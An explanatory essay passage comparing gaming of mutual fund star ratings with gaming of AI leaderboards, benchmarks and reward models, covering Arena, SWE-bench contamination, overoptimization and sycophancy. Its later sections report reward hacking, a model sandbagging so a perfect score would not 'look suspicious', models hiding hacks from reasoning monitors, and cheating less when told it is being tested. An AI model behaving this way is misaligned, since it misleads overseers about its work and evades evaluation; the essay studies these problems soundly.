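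The reform also gave funds a new reason to care about the borders between categories. Cohen, Kim and So say that box jumpers, funds that move from one category to another, exploit these borders. Morningstar could make comparisons fairer with narrower categories, but that would create more borders for funds to cross.

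## Do AI leaderboards produce the same behaviour?

Researchers have found that several of the fund companies' practices have close equivalents on AI leaderboards. Some do less damage there, because the effect of luck can fade much faster from a model's score than from a fund's rating.

The best-documented case is Arena, a website that began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. By June 2026, visitors had made more than 10 million of these comparisons (Constantin, 2026, *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*). Arena was then earning revenue at an annual rate of $100 million by selling detailed performance data to AI developers and other businesses. Like Morningstar, it sells to some of the companies it ranks.

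### From votes to a score

If Arena ranked models by the share of votes they won, a model that had faced weak opponents would look too good. Arena's *FAQ* explains that it uses the Bradley-Terry model instead, a statistical method for paired comparisons that resembles chess ratings. Each model has a strength π, and the chance that model i beats model j is

P(i beats j) = π_i / (π_i + π_j)

A computer finds the set of strengths that makes the actual votes most probable. Suppose A wins two thirds of its contests with B, and B wins three quarters of its contests with C. A is then twice as strong as B, and B is three times as strong as C. The method predicts that A will beat C with odds of 6 to 1, or 86% of the time, even if the two have never met. On the chess scale, the lead in points is

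400 × log10(π_i / π_j)

so odds of 2 to 1 are worth 120 points and odds of 10 to 1 are worth 400.

The leading models' scores are close. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly report from a Chinese technology site, listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 first with 1507 points in the week to September 6, 2026. Every model in the top ten had at least 1492. A model with a 15-point lead wins about 52% of the votes. The margin of error on the leader's score was 5 points. A small boost can therefore move a model several places, much as a hundredth of a point of MRAR can move a fund across a cutoff.

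### Private variants

An AI developer can do with models what a fund company does with incubated funds. Arena lets developers enter unreleased models under code names and see the results privately, and it publishes scores only for the models they release.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data on 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. For the first three months of 2025, it found 27 private variants from Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models, 10 from Google and none from academic laboratories. Meta had 16 more on Arena's separate leaderboard for models that work with images. Most of the researchers worked for Cohere, a rival developer whose models also appear on Arena.

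The highest-scoring of 27 equally good variants should beat their average by about two standard deviations by luck, as the best of 27 funds does. But luck affects the variants' scores much less than it affects the funds' results. It comes from which visitors voted and what they asked, and its effect shrinks as votes accumulate. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a model's score has a standard deviation of about 347/√n points after n votes against evenly matched opponents. After 3,000 votes that is about 6 points, so the best of 27 variants gains about 13 points by luck and the best of 50 about 14.

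In its reply to the paper, Arena gave a similar figure of about 11 points for 50 variants with 3,000 votes. Singh and colleagues give much higher estimates, which conflict with each other. In the main text of their paper, testing 20 variants adds about 50 points, but in a summary, 10 variants add about 100. The 100-point figure may be left over from an earlier simulation. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note that takes Arena's side, objected that the original simulation drew scores from a bell curve, so the width of the curve determined the result.

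Arena's note simulated identical variants, whose scores differ only by luck, whereas Singh and colleagues assumed that the variants also differ in true strength. For the best of 20 variants to gain 50 points, the scores need a standard deviation of about 27 points, and luck alone would produce that only if each variant had fewer than 200 votes. Most of the 50 points would therefore have to come from real differences in how much voters like the variants. Arena considers selecting for these differences a good use of its service because it helps developers find their best models.

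Singh and colleagues also ran two live tests. In the first, they entered two identical copies of a small Cohere model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. The margins of error overlap, as Arena replied, but a developer that could publish only the higher score would still have gained four places by luck. The second test used two versions of a larger model, both candidates for release. They scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. Luck would rarely produce a gap that wide, although the paper shows the extremes of the scores observed.

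New votes soon shrink a lead that came from luck. If Arena pools old and new votes, a lead of 11 points earned on 3,000 votes falls to 5.5 after 3,000 more. By the time the model has 27,000 votes, about as many as Claude Fable 5 had in September 2026, the lead is down to 1.2 points. By contrast, a fund's lucky year can stay in its rating for a decade. But the developer still has the inflated score at launch, when the model is likely to get the most attention.

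The two sides disagree about whether private testing was open to everyone. Singh and colleagues call it an unstated policy that favored a few large companies. Arena answers that it published the policy in March 2024, that any developer may submit variants, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025. Even if the policy was public and open to all, it could still favor companies with the staff and money to use it.

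Arena has changed its rules since the dispute, but its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, updated on April 30, 2026, still allows developers to test several variants privately and withdraw any of them. If a developer releases a privately tested model, Arena marks the score "preliminary" until enough people have voted after the release. Singh and colleagues had wanted Arena to publish every score and limit each developer to, for example, three variants at a time.

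### A model made for the voters

Arena's defense of private testing depends on voters preferring better models. But in April 2025 Arena complained about a model that Meta had adapted to win votes. It wrote that Meta "should have made it clearer" that its entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", in a statement reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2025).

When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone could download, its launch announcement gave an Arena score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version", which was not the version people could download. After complaints, Arena tested the downloadable version, and AINews reports that several older rivals beat it, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

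Meta had not clearly broken a rule. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that Arena did not specifically forbid customized versions and that Meta had labelled its entry "experimental". But Meta left out that the score did not apply to the model people could download. This is worse for the customer than incubation, where the fund that opens to the public is the one that earned the record. Arena now requires developers who preview a model on its site to confirm in writing that they will release the same one.

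Arena also published more than 2,000 of the disputed contests. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the experimental version's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. These features suggest what Meta thought voters would like, but the contests can't show how much each one helped, since the model may have differed in other ways.

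Arena's researchers had measured the effect of style more directly in August 2024. They added differences in length and formatting to the calculation, which in simplified form became

log odds that i beats j = (strength of i − strength of j) + γ × (difference in style)

If longer answers tend to win when the models are otherwise well matched, γ is positive, and the calculation attributes the extra wins to length instead of strength. Length affected the results far more than headings, lists or bold type did. With this "style control", smaller models such as GPT-4o mini fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose.

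The correction makes padding less useful, but it could also penalize a model whose answers are longer because they contain more information. It also covers only the features that Arena measures, so a developer can still try to win votes with flattery or a cheerful tone.

### Who gets the data

All fund companies can read Morningstar's formula, but some developers on Arena can learn much more than others about what the judges ask. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the data from Arena's contests and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 29.7%. Arena showed some companies' models far more often than others. On its busiest day, a Google or OpenAI model appeared in 34% of contests, compared with 3.3% for a model from the startup Reka. Private variants also bring in data. When Cohere went from one variant to three, its share of the prompts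 rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

Arena objected that open models had taken part in 40.9% of contests, not 8.8% as it understood the paper to claim. The figures differ mostly because the lower one covers only fully open-source models. Adding those with downloadable weights brings Singh and colleagues' own total to 38.6%. Arena also says that it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience, and that its calculation corrects for this. The correction may keep the scores unbiased, but Arena still collects more data on those models than on others.

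The data are useful partly because visitors repeat themselves. Of the prompts that Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. To measure the possible benefit, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model with different amounts of Arena data. They tested them on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena, with another AI model as the judge, and on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam:

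| Share of Arena data in training | Wins against Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The trained models got much better at Arena's kind of question but did not improve on MMLU, an exam that tests knowledge. This looks like gaming, although the training might have made the models more helpful in conversation, which MMLU does not measure.

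Arena replied that ArenaHard has no human voters, so the result does not prove anything about its own leaderboard. Singh and colleagues chose ArenaHard because its rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's. But that correlation comes from models in general, and it could be weaker for models trained specifically on Arena's prompts. The experiment is good evidence that developers can train models to do well on these prompts, but weaker evidence of how many votes they would gain.

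### Models that disappear

Arena decides when to retire a model from its contests, so developers can't hide failures by removing models as easily as fund companies can by closing funds. Singh and colleagues found that Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 public models without telling their developers, though its code listed only 47 as retired. Removal affected slightly more of the open models (88% to 89%) than the proprietary ones (80%).

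These removals can distort the scores of the models that remain. Singh and colleagues simulated contests among four models on two kinds of task. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on the first kind but only 20% on the second. Nearly all the early contests used the first kind, and the second became more common later. When D stayed, B began to lose to it. When they removed D after the first phase, B kept its early wins and avoided the later losses, so it ranked too high.

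Visitors' questions have changed, with the share in languages other than English rising from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. The simulation uses assumed win rates, so it shows that removing models can reorder a ranking but not how much removals have reordered Arena's. Arena now keeps a public list of retired models, which makes the problem easier to study.

### Why reusing a test did little harm

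Many leaderboards rank models on a fixed set of questions with known answers rather than by votes. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, describes the usual method of splitting a collection of data in two. Developers train their models on one part and test them on the other. Developers who check their progress against the same test for years may end up choosing models that happen to suit its questions. If so, those models should lose their lead on new questions, as five-star funds lose theirs after the rating.

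Two studies from 2019 found much less of this than one would expect. In one, Benjamin Recht and colleagues made a new version of ImageNet, a test of image recognition, by following the original procedure as closely as they could. Existing models scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new images, but their ranking hardly changed. Models that had done better on the old test tended to drop slightly less, whereas they would have dropped more if their lead had been luck. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably a little harder.

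Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues studied more than 100 competitions on the website Kaggle. Contestants could see a public ranking throughout each competition, but the final ranking used data they had never been scored on. The two rankings usually agreed well, with little sign of serious overfitting (fitting a model to the quirks of particular data). Contestants had reason to avoid overfitting because winners were chosen by their scores on the hidden data.

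The size of these tests explains much of the result. ImageNet's standard test has 50,000 images. For a model that gets 75% of them right, the standard deviation due to luck is about 0.19 percentage points, so the luckiest of 1,000 equally good models would score only about 0.6 points above its true accuracy. Between 2012 and 2019, the leading models improved by more than 20 points. If true accuracy varies among models with a standard deviation of five points, skill accounts for more than 99% of the variation in scores under the earlier formula, compared with about a tenth for three-year fund records.

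In Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". The 2019 studies help explain how an obviously flawed method could still guide a field in the right direction.

### When the answers are in the training data

The 2019 results assume that models have not trained on the test. Language models train on enormous amounts of public text and code, which may include the test questions and answers. This is called contamination, and a developer can cause it by accident.

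The clearest recent case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks that OpenAI published in August 2024. For each task, the model gets a problem report from a real software project and has to write a fix that passes tests it can't see. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

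OpenAI's engineers reviewed 138 tasks that an earlier model often failed, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). One test required a function called "get_annotation", although the task description never mentioned that name. A model that solved every task except those 82 would score about 84%, not far above the record of 80.9%.

Models had nevertheless solved some of the tasks they should have failed. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Those tasks are worth 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the record score had risen in the previous six months. On one of them, the model's written reasoning mentioned the software release that had introduced the unstated feature.

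OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three other models about the tasks for up to 15 turns each. GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced details of some of the problems or fixes. Gemini gave the exact correction for one task when given only the task's ID. This is strong evidence that all three had seen some of the answers, but it doesn't measure how much that raised their scores.

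OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro, but soon had to retract that recommendation too. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates the retraction to July 8, 2026. The best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, but OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Some have tests so loose that an incomplete fix passes. Human reviewers found other faults in about a quarter of all the tasks, mostly hidden or misleading requirements. A model that failed all of those could score no more than about 75%, below the best score of 80.3%.

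The record score is higher than that, so the best model must have passed some tests by guessing or by knowing the answer. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the research firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories. Copying solutions this way games the test even if the model's developer never intended it.

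A developer that stops reporting a test also deserves some suspicion, since funds often replace an index after trailing it. OpenAI's case for dropping its test is stronger than most funds' because it published examples of the test's faults, and its evidence of contamination covers its own models as well as its rivals'. Artificial Analysis, which doesn't compete with OpenAI, had already made a similar decision.

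### Do the rankings survive contamination?

Recht and Roelofs studied the reuse of tests that models had not trained on. These audits don't refute their reassuring results, but they show that the results may not apply to language models. If every developer's training data contained the same test answers, all the scores would be too high, but the ranking could still be right. If some models had seen more of the answers than others, the ranking would change.

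Testing this requires new questions of the same kind and difficulty, as in Recht's study. Hugh Zhang and colleagues wrote such a set in 2024 for a popular test of school arithmetic. Some families of models did clearly worse on the new questions, while the leading models did about as well as before. Contamination was therefore uneven, at least on that test, and it inflated the scores of some of the weaker models. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) recommends that coding leaderboards publish a second score on any cleaner subset of their tasks, which would allow a similar comparison.

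The most visible change in a ranking came in October 2026, when Artificial Analysis updated its Intelligence Index, which combines several tests. *The Biggest Benchmark in AI Just Updated* (Pearl, 2026) reports that about 60% of the new version uses private questions or hidden answers. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, fell from fourth place to ninth within days of its debut. The gap between the best open and closed models widened from 3 points to 12.

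That fall could mean that Kimi's developers had tuned the model to public questions, but Artificial Analysis had also changed what the index measures. The physicist Stephen Hsu suggested that American models were better at mathematics and science, which Chinese laboratories had not made a priority. Comparing Kimi's scores on public and private questions of the same kind would help tell these explanations apart.

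Tests can also stop being useful because models really have improved. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, calling it "exceptional" but saturated, meaning that it could no longer distinguish the best models from one another. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists GPQA Diamond among the firm's older tests, along with MMLU-Pro, LiveCodeBench and the original Humanity's Last Exam. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Solaiman, 2026) reports that nearly half of 60 language-model tests showed saturation. Expert-curated tests lasted longer, but keeping the test data private made no clear difference. If leaked answers were the main reason that scores rise, private tests should have lasted longer too.

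Developers advertise high rankings much as fund companies advertise star ratings. The day after the new index appeared, Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon, which Artificial Analysis had already tested and ranked first. Google had not yet released the model, but it mentioned the ranking in the second sentence of its announcement.

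## What happens when an AI model is trained against a known reward model?

A language model trained against a reward model usually gives better answers at first. If the training goes on long enough, its scores keep rising while its answers get worse. Luck alone does not cause that decline. A fund with a lucky record falls back toward the average, but its good record doesn't make it worse than average.

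### The training loop

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) divides the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), into two steps. In the first step, the developer collects pairs of answers to the same prompts, records which answer people preferred, and trains a reward model to predict those choices. The prediction uses the same Bradley-Terry formula as Arena's ranking, applied to single answers. If the reward model scores one answer 2 and another 1, the predicted chance that people prefer the first is e² / (e² + e¹), or 73%.

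In the second step, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The adjusted model then writes new answers, and the cycle repeats. Training tries to maximize

average score − λ × distance from the starting model

The distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the probabilities of different answers have moved. If a model now always gives an answer it used to give one time in ten, the divergence for that prompt is the natural logarithm of 10, or about 2.3. The number λ sets how large the penalty is for a given divergence. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, stresses that the model learns from its own current answers. As those answers change, they can become unlike the ones the developer used to train the reward model.

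A simpler method, called best-of-n, does not change the language model. The model writes n answers to a prompt, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score, much as a fund company keeps the best of its incubated funds.

A score can influence a model in three ways. First, training finds high-scoring answers by trial and error. This works even though nobody could read the reward model as a formula, since it may consist of billions of numbers. Second, developers look at scores when they choose reward models and training methods. Third, a capable model may reason about how its work will be graded and write for the grader. This is the closest to what a fund manager does after reading Morningstar's methodology.

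### Why more training can make answers worse

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured the problem in 2022 in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Paying people to judge answers throughout training would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and called its scores "gold". They had it compare 100,000 pairs of answers and used 90,000 of the comparisons to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

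The gold score rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the curves that fitted best were

best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

Here α describes the early gain and β the harm from going further, and both depend on the proxy. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α / (2β), where the gold score is α² / (4β). The divergence for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, so each distance corresponds to a number of answers. With the illustrative values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak comes at d = 2:

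| Answers per prompt | Distance d | Proxy score of the chosen answer | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 0.74 |
| 147 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 0.75 |

The proxy column gives the expected best of n scores, assuming that scores follow a bell curve, as in the incubation table. Choosing from 22,000 answers instead of six triples the proxy score, but the chosen answer is hardly any better. This is overoptimization, which means optimizing a proxy so far that results on the true goal stop improving or get worse.

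Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it still fitted when they tested it at values up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning had to move the model much further than best-of-n to produce the same gain or harm. The two methods' results looked more alike when compared at equal proxy scores instead of equal distances, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

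Noise in the scores is not enough to explain the fall. In the earlier model of skill and luck, a fund with a better record always has a higher expected skill, although the difference is smaller than it looks. Similarly, if a proxy score equals the gold score plus bell-curve noise, the expected gold score rises with the proxy. Gao and colleagues think the main cause is "extremal" Goodhart, another of Manheim and Garrabrant's four mechanisms. The earlier example of a reward model that favors length works this way if longer answers are better only up to a point and training goes past it.

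Errors also last longer in reward models than in markets. A fund's luck one month doesn't carry over to the next, but a reward model that overrates a certain kind of answer will keep overrating it. Once the AI model produces such answers in training, it can be rewarded for them thousands of times.

Larger proxies reduced the harm. More comparisons also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 were hardly better than guessing. The gold model's preferences were correct by definition, so the experiment leaves out errors that arise when people choose an answer that only looks right.

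### What later work confirms and revises

The curve also appears in training methods without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a language model directly on people's choices, with GPT-4 as the judge of quality. The 2022 formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic curve.

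Gao and colleagues had not found a clean rule for the effect of more data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes one, with reasoning that resembles the arithmetic of fund incubation. With M comparisons, the developer has information on at most 2M answers. If the answers' true quality follows a bell curve, the best of 2M answers is at most about √(2 × log 2M) standard deviations above average, and no training method can be expected to beat that. In the simplest case, where every answer suits every prompt, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises this ceiling only from about 3.8 standard deviations to 5.2.

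A test of the rule used a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and prompts from Arena. It measured the highest gold score that best-of-n could reach with each proxy, using up to 8,192 answers. For the smallest proxies, the square root of log M, where M is the amount of data, explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, and a straight line in M explained 57.1%. Plain log M explained 99.0%, so those data hardly distinguish it from the square root, although tests on the larger proxies favored the square root when the labels had no errors. With either curve, extra data helps less and less, and the distance a developer can safely train grows only with the logarithm of the data.

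Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model and did not train one. *Better Call Reward* (2026) did use reinforcement learning, on a model that answers legal questions, and compared the proxy reward with correct answers instead of a gold model's opinion. Early in a run of 476 steps, the results were

| Training step | Proxy reward | Share of 84 questions answered correctly |
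|---|---|---|
| 15 | −0.350 | 50% |
| 30 | −0.342 | 44% |
| 45 | −0.088 | 33% |

The fall amounts to only 14 questions, but a larger test confirmed it. Of 320 questions, the trained model got 141 wrong that it had answered correctly before training, and only four went from wrong to right. Its answers had become 86 words longer, with more citations and legal jargon. At step 45, the KL divergence was still below 0.01, where the 2022 curves are rising steeply. A developer therefore can't assume that a distance that was safe in one experiment will be safe in another.

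It is less clear whether bigger language models overoptimize more. Gao and colleagues found that models of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their peaks at almost the same distance. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), calls the rise-and-fall pattern remarkably consistent across model sizes. But *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that the 2022 finding rests on only those two sizes. It also cites other work in which more capable agents often got higher proxy rewards and lower true rewards. It would be good news if size had little effect, but two models are too few to establish that.

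### Does a higher-ranked reward model teach better?

Many developers download a reward model instead of training their own, and rankings help them choose. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 100 reward models on 1,865 prompts. For most prompts, the reward model must score the one correct answer above three wrong ones, so guessing earns 25%. One part checks for arbitrary preferences among equally good answers, such as "red" and "green" when the prompt asks for a color of the rainbow. The top model, from Skywork, scored 84.1 overall but only 66.3 on judging whether answers followed precise instructions.

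The ranking replaced an older one that no longer helped people choose among the best reward models. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among top models, higher scores on the first RewardBench correlated with worse results after training. Leading models scored about 20 points lower on the new test than on the old one. Malik and colleagues noticed that scores on the two versions agreed less closely for other developers' reward models than for their own, which may mean that some developers had tuned their models to the old test.

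RewardBench 2 scores predict best-of-n results well. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose among 16 answers to questions from seven other tests, and the results had a correlation of 0.87 with the models' RewardBench 2 scores. The scores were only a rough guide to results in reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues used 17 different reward models to train the same language model, which started with an average of 54.1 on nine tests. Among reward models built from the same line of models as the language model, those with RewardBench 2 scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 raised its average to around 60. Some of the highest-ranked reward models came from a different line, and these often did not improve it at all.

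A low score is a good reason to reject a reward model, but a high score is a weak reason to prefer it. Star ratings turned out to be useful for choosing mutual funds in much the same way.

Razin and colleagues explain how a more accurate reward model can teach worse. Accuracy is the share of pairs that a reward model puts in the right order, and it ignores the size of the gap between the scores. But training learns from the gaps, and only from gaps between answers that the language model actually gives. Suppose it nearly always gives one of two answers to a question and very rarely a third:

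| Answer | How often the model gives it | Score from reward model A | Score from reward model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | About half the time | 0.51 | 0.9 |
| Mediocre | About half the time | 0.49 | 0.1 |
| Terrible | Almost never | −1 | 0.5 |

Reward model A ranks all three pairs correctly. B wrongly ranks the terrible answer above the mediocre one, so its accuracy is two thirds. But B scores the good answer well above the mediocre one, while A gives them almost the same score. The scores used in training have a variance of 0.0001 with A and 0.16 with B. Razin and colleagues prove that the minimum time needed for a given improvement is inversely proportional to the cube root of this variance. A's variance is 1,600 times smaller, so its minimum time is about 12 times as long.

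Multiplying A's scores by a constant would widen the gap, but developers usually put reward models on a common scale first. Most of A's scale is then taken up by an answer that hardly ever occurs. A's advantage in accuracy would matter more to a language model that often gave the terrible answer. A reward model can therefore suit one language model and not another, which might partly explain why mixing lines of models worked badly in the RewardBench 2 experiments.

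Some of the proofs rely on a simplified model that stores a separate number for every possible answer, but Razin and colleagues report that experiments on real models with up to 8 billion parameters agreed with the theory. In some experiments, training on a proxy even worked better than training on the true reward. These results are about the speed of learning, though, and with unlimited training an inaccurate reward model still risks overoptimization.

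### The update that flattered its users

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

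OpenAI had given more weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. According to the newsletter article *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, the new signal weakened other reward models used in training. Some of the company's testers thought the model seemed slightly "off", but nobody had told them to look for sycophancy. The update did well in A/B tests, which compare how different groups of users react to two versions, and OpenAI released it.

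Training increased the share of answers that users liked, and OpenAI then judged the result partly by whether users liked it. That test couldn't reveal a flaw it shared with the reward. In its first statement, reposted as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

The OpenAI case is the best-known example of overoptimization in a product, but it tests the theory less well than the experiments do. OpenAI changed several things at once, and its explanation does not separate the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from the effects of the other changes.

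### Models that reason about the grader

The models in the 2022 experiments were too weak to manipulate a reward model on purpose. Newer models sometimes discuss their graders in the reasoning they write before answering. It is hard to tell from ordinary behavior how much this matters, because a model trying to help the user and one trying to please the grader act the same whenever the grader rewards helpfulness.

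Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate the two. They made two copies of a model and trained each on invented documents. One set of documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other set said the reverse. Both copies then got a programming task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, did this with copies saved at different points in the training of OpenAI's o3. The promise was broken in

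| | Grader said to reward finishing the task | Grader said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% of attempts | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 percentage points to 78. A general improvement in the later copy's ability to absorb documents is an unlikely explanation, because in 14 coding tests about harmless matters such as the style of quotation marks, the grader's supposed preferences gained influence over the course of training, while the influence of users' and OpenAI leadership's preferences, when set against each other, changed comparatively little.

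The o3 copies had no safety training, so the percentages do not describe the product OpenAI released. Højmark and colleagues also cite an example from Anthropic's report on its Claude Mythos model. The model had obtained the correct answers without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". In August 2026, the evaluation group METR reported that AI agents in another company's evaluation had apparently tried to learn how they were being scored.

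Developers can rely on such reasoning only if training has not made it misleading. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not used for any product, in which a penalty for reward hacking (getting a high score by a shortcut instead of doing the task) also applied to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results. Words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of hacking in the solutions increased by 26%. The share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

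If those last two figures count the same hacks, unmentioned hacks became about four times as common, while openly discussed ones fell by only a tenth. In a comparable run where the penalty did not depend on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before. The penalty is therefore the likely cause of the change, though the evidence is only one pair of small runs.

Measured cheating seems to be falling. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Such results are hard to interpret if a model behaves differently when it recognizes a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), the pseudonymous researcher peralice put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in a programming environment with an obvious opportunity to cheat,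 and it cheated in 34% of attempts. When the prompt began with a line saying the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behavior, the rate fell to 7%. The same line made little difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%).

That experiment took a couple of days and used one environment, and peralice calls it "very tentative". But it suggests a parallel with portfolio pumping, which declined most at the quarter-ends that regulators were known to watch. Researchers need to know which training pressures make such behavior more common, and Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a framework for measuring them.

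### Where the comparison with funds fails

A fund gets one overall rating a month, or 480 in forty years. To test their rule, Aouad and colleagues generated about a million answers (8,192 for each of 128 prompts), and they could have generated more. By the incubation arithmetic, the best of ten unskilled funds beats the average by about 1.5 standard deviations, while the best of 60,000 answers beats it by 4.3. No fund company can start 60,000 funds, or replay the same three years of the market with a slightly different portfolio. Reinforcement learning is even faster, because each round builds on what scored well in the last. A single training run could expose weaknesses in a score that fund managers might take decades to discover.

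The law can also deter a fund manager in ways it cannot deter a model. When Van Kampen hid the source of its fund's return, the SEC fined the company and fined its chief investment officer $25,000. A manager who knows that such a case can bring a fine and damage a career may pass up a chance to game the ratings. A model in training has no money or license for a court to take away. Its developer can be liable for the product, but may not know which flaw in the reward model the training has exploited. Training can penalize a model only by lowering its score, and as Google's run shows, that can teach the model to hide the behavior instead of giving it up.

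A fund's rating can also be checked against its later returns. A five-star rating may mislead buyers for years, but eventually anyone can compare what the fund earned with an index, and nearly all the research on star ratings depends on that comparison. Most answers from a language model can't be checked this way. Someone who gets bad advice in a confident tone may never find out it was bad, and even a million users' reactions do not measure whether the advice was good. This is why researchers use gold models, which are proxies themselves. Programming and mathematics are partial exceptions because a computer can check the result, although OpenAI's audits of coding tests found that many of those checks were faulty.

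AI researchers can test for intent with experiments that fund researchers can't run. Højmark and colleagues could change what a model had learned about its grader and repeat the same task hundreds of times. Nobody can give two copies of a fund manager opposite accounts of how Morningstar awards stars and see which one buys stocks at the close, so Kim had to look for intent in differences of one or two basis points on the last day of the month.

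## Would hiding or redesigning the score help?

A small model shows when gaming ruins a score and when it does little harm. Suppose each fund has a quality q, which the rater wants to measure, and a gaming ability a. The fund company can add g points to the score without improving the fund. It earns k for each point and pays g²/(2a), so a company with a high a games cheaply. Its profit from gaming is

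k × g − g²/(2a)

which is largest when g = k × a. The published score is therefore

score = q + k × a

This simplifies the model in *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019), which studies people who want to impress an observer. If q and a are independent and vary equally among funds, quality accounts for 1/(1 + k²) of the variation in scores, which is all of it when k is 0, half when k is 1 and a fifth when k is 2. Only the reward differs between these cases, not the scoring formula or the companies. Frankel and Kartik also point out that showing a score to more people can make it worse for those who already used it. For example, if brokers and advertisers start to rely on the stars, k goes up and everyone learns less from the stars.

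If every company has the same gaming ability, each adds the same k × a to its score and the ranking doesn't change. *Scoring Strategic Agents* (Ball, 2019) explains that a reader who knows this amount can subtract it. Each company still wastes k² × a/2. The ranking becomes less accurate only when some companies can game the score more easily than others. For example, a fund that owns small-company stocks can move their closing prices more easily than a fund that owns large-company stocks, and a fund near the border of a weak category can cross into it while most others can't.

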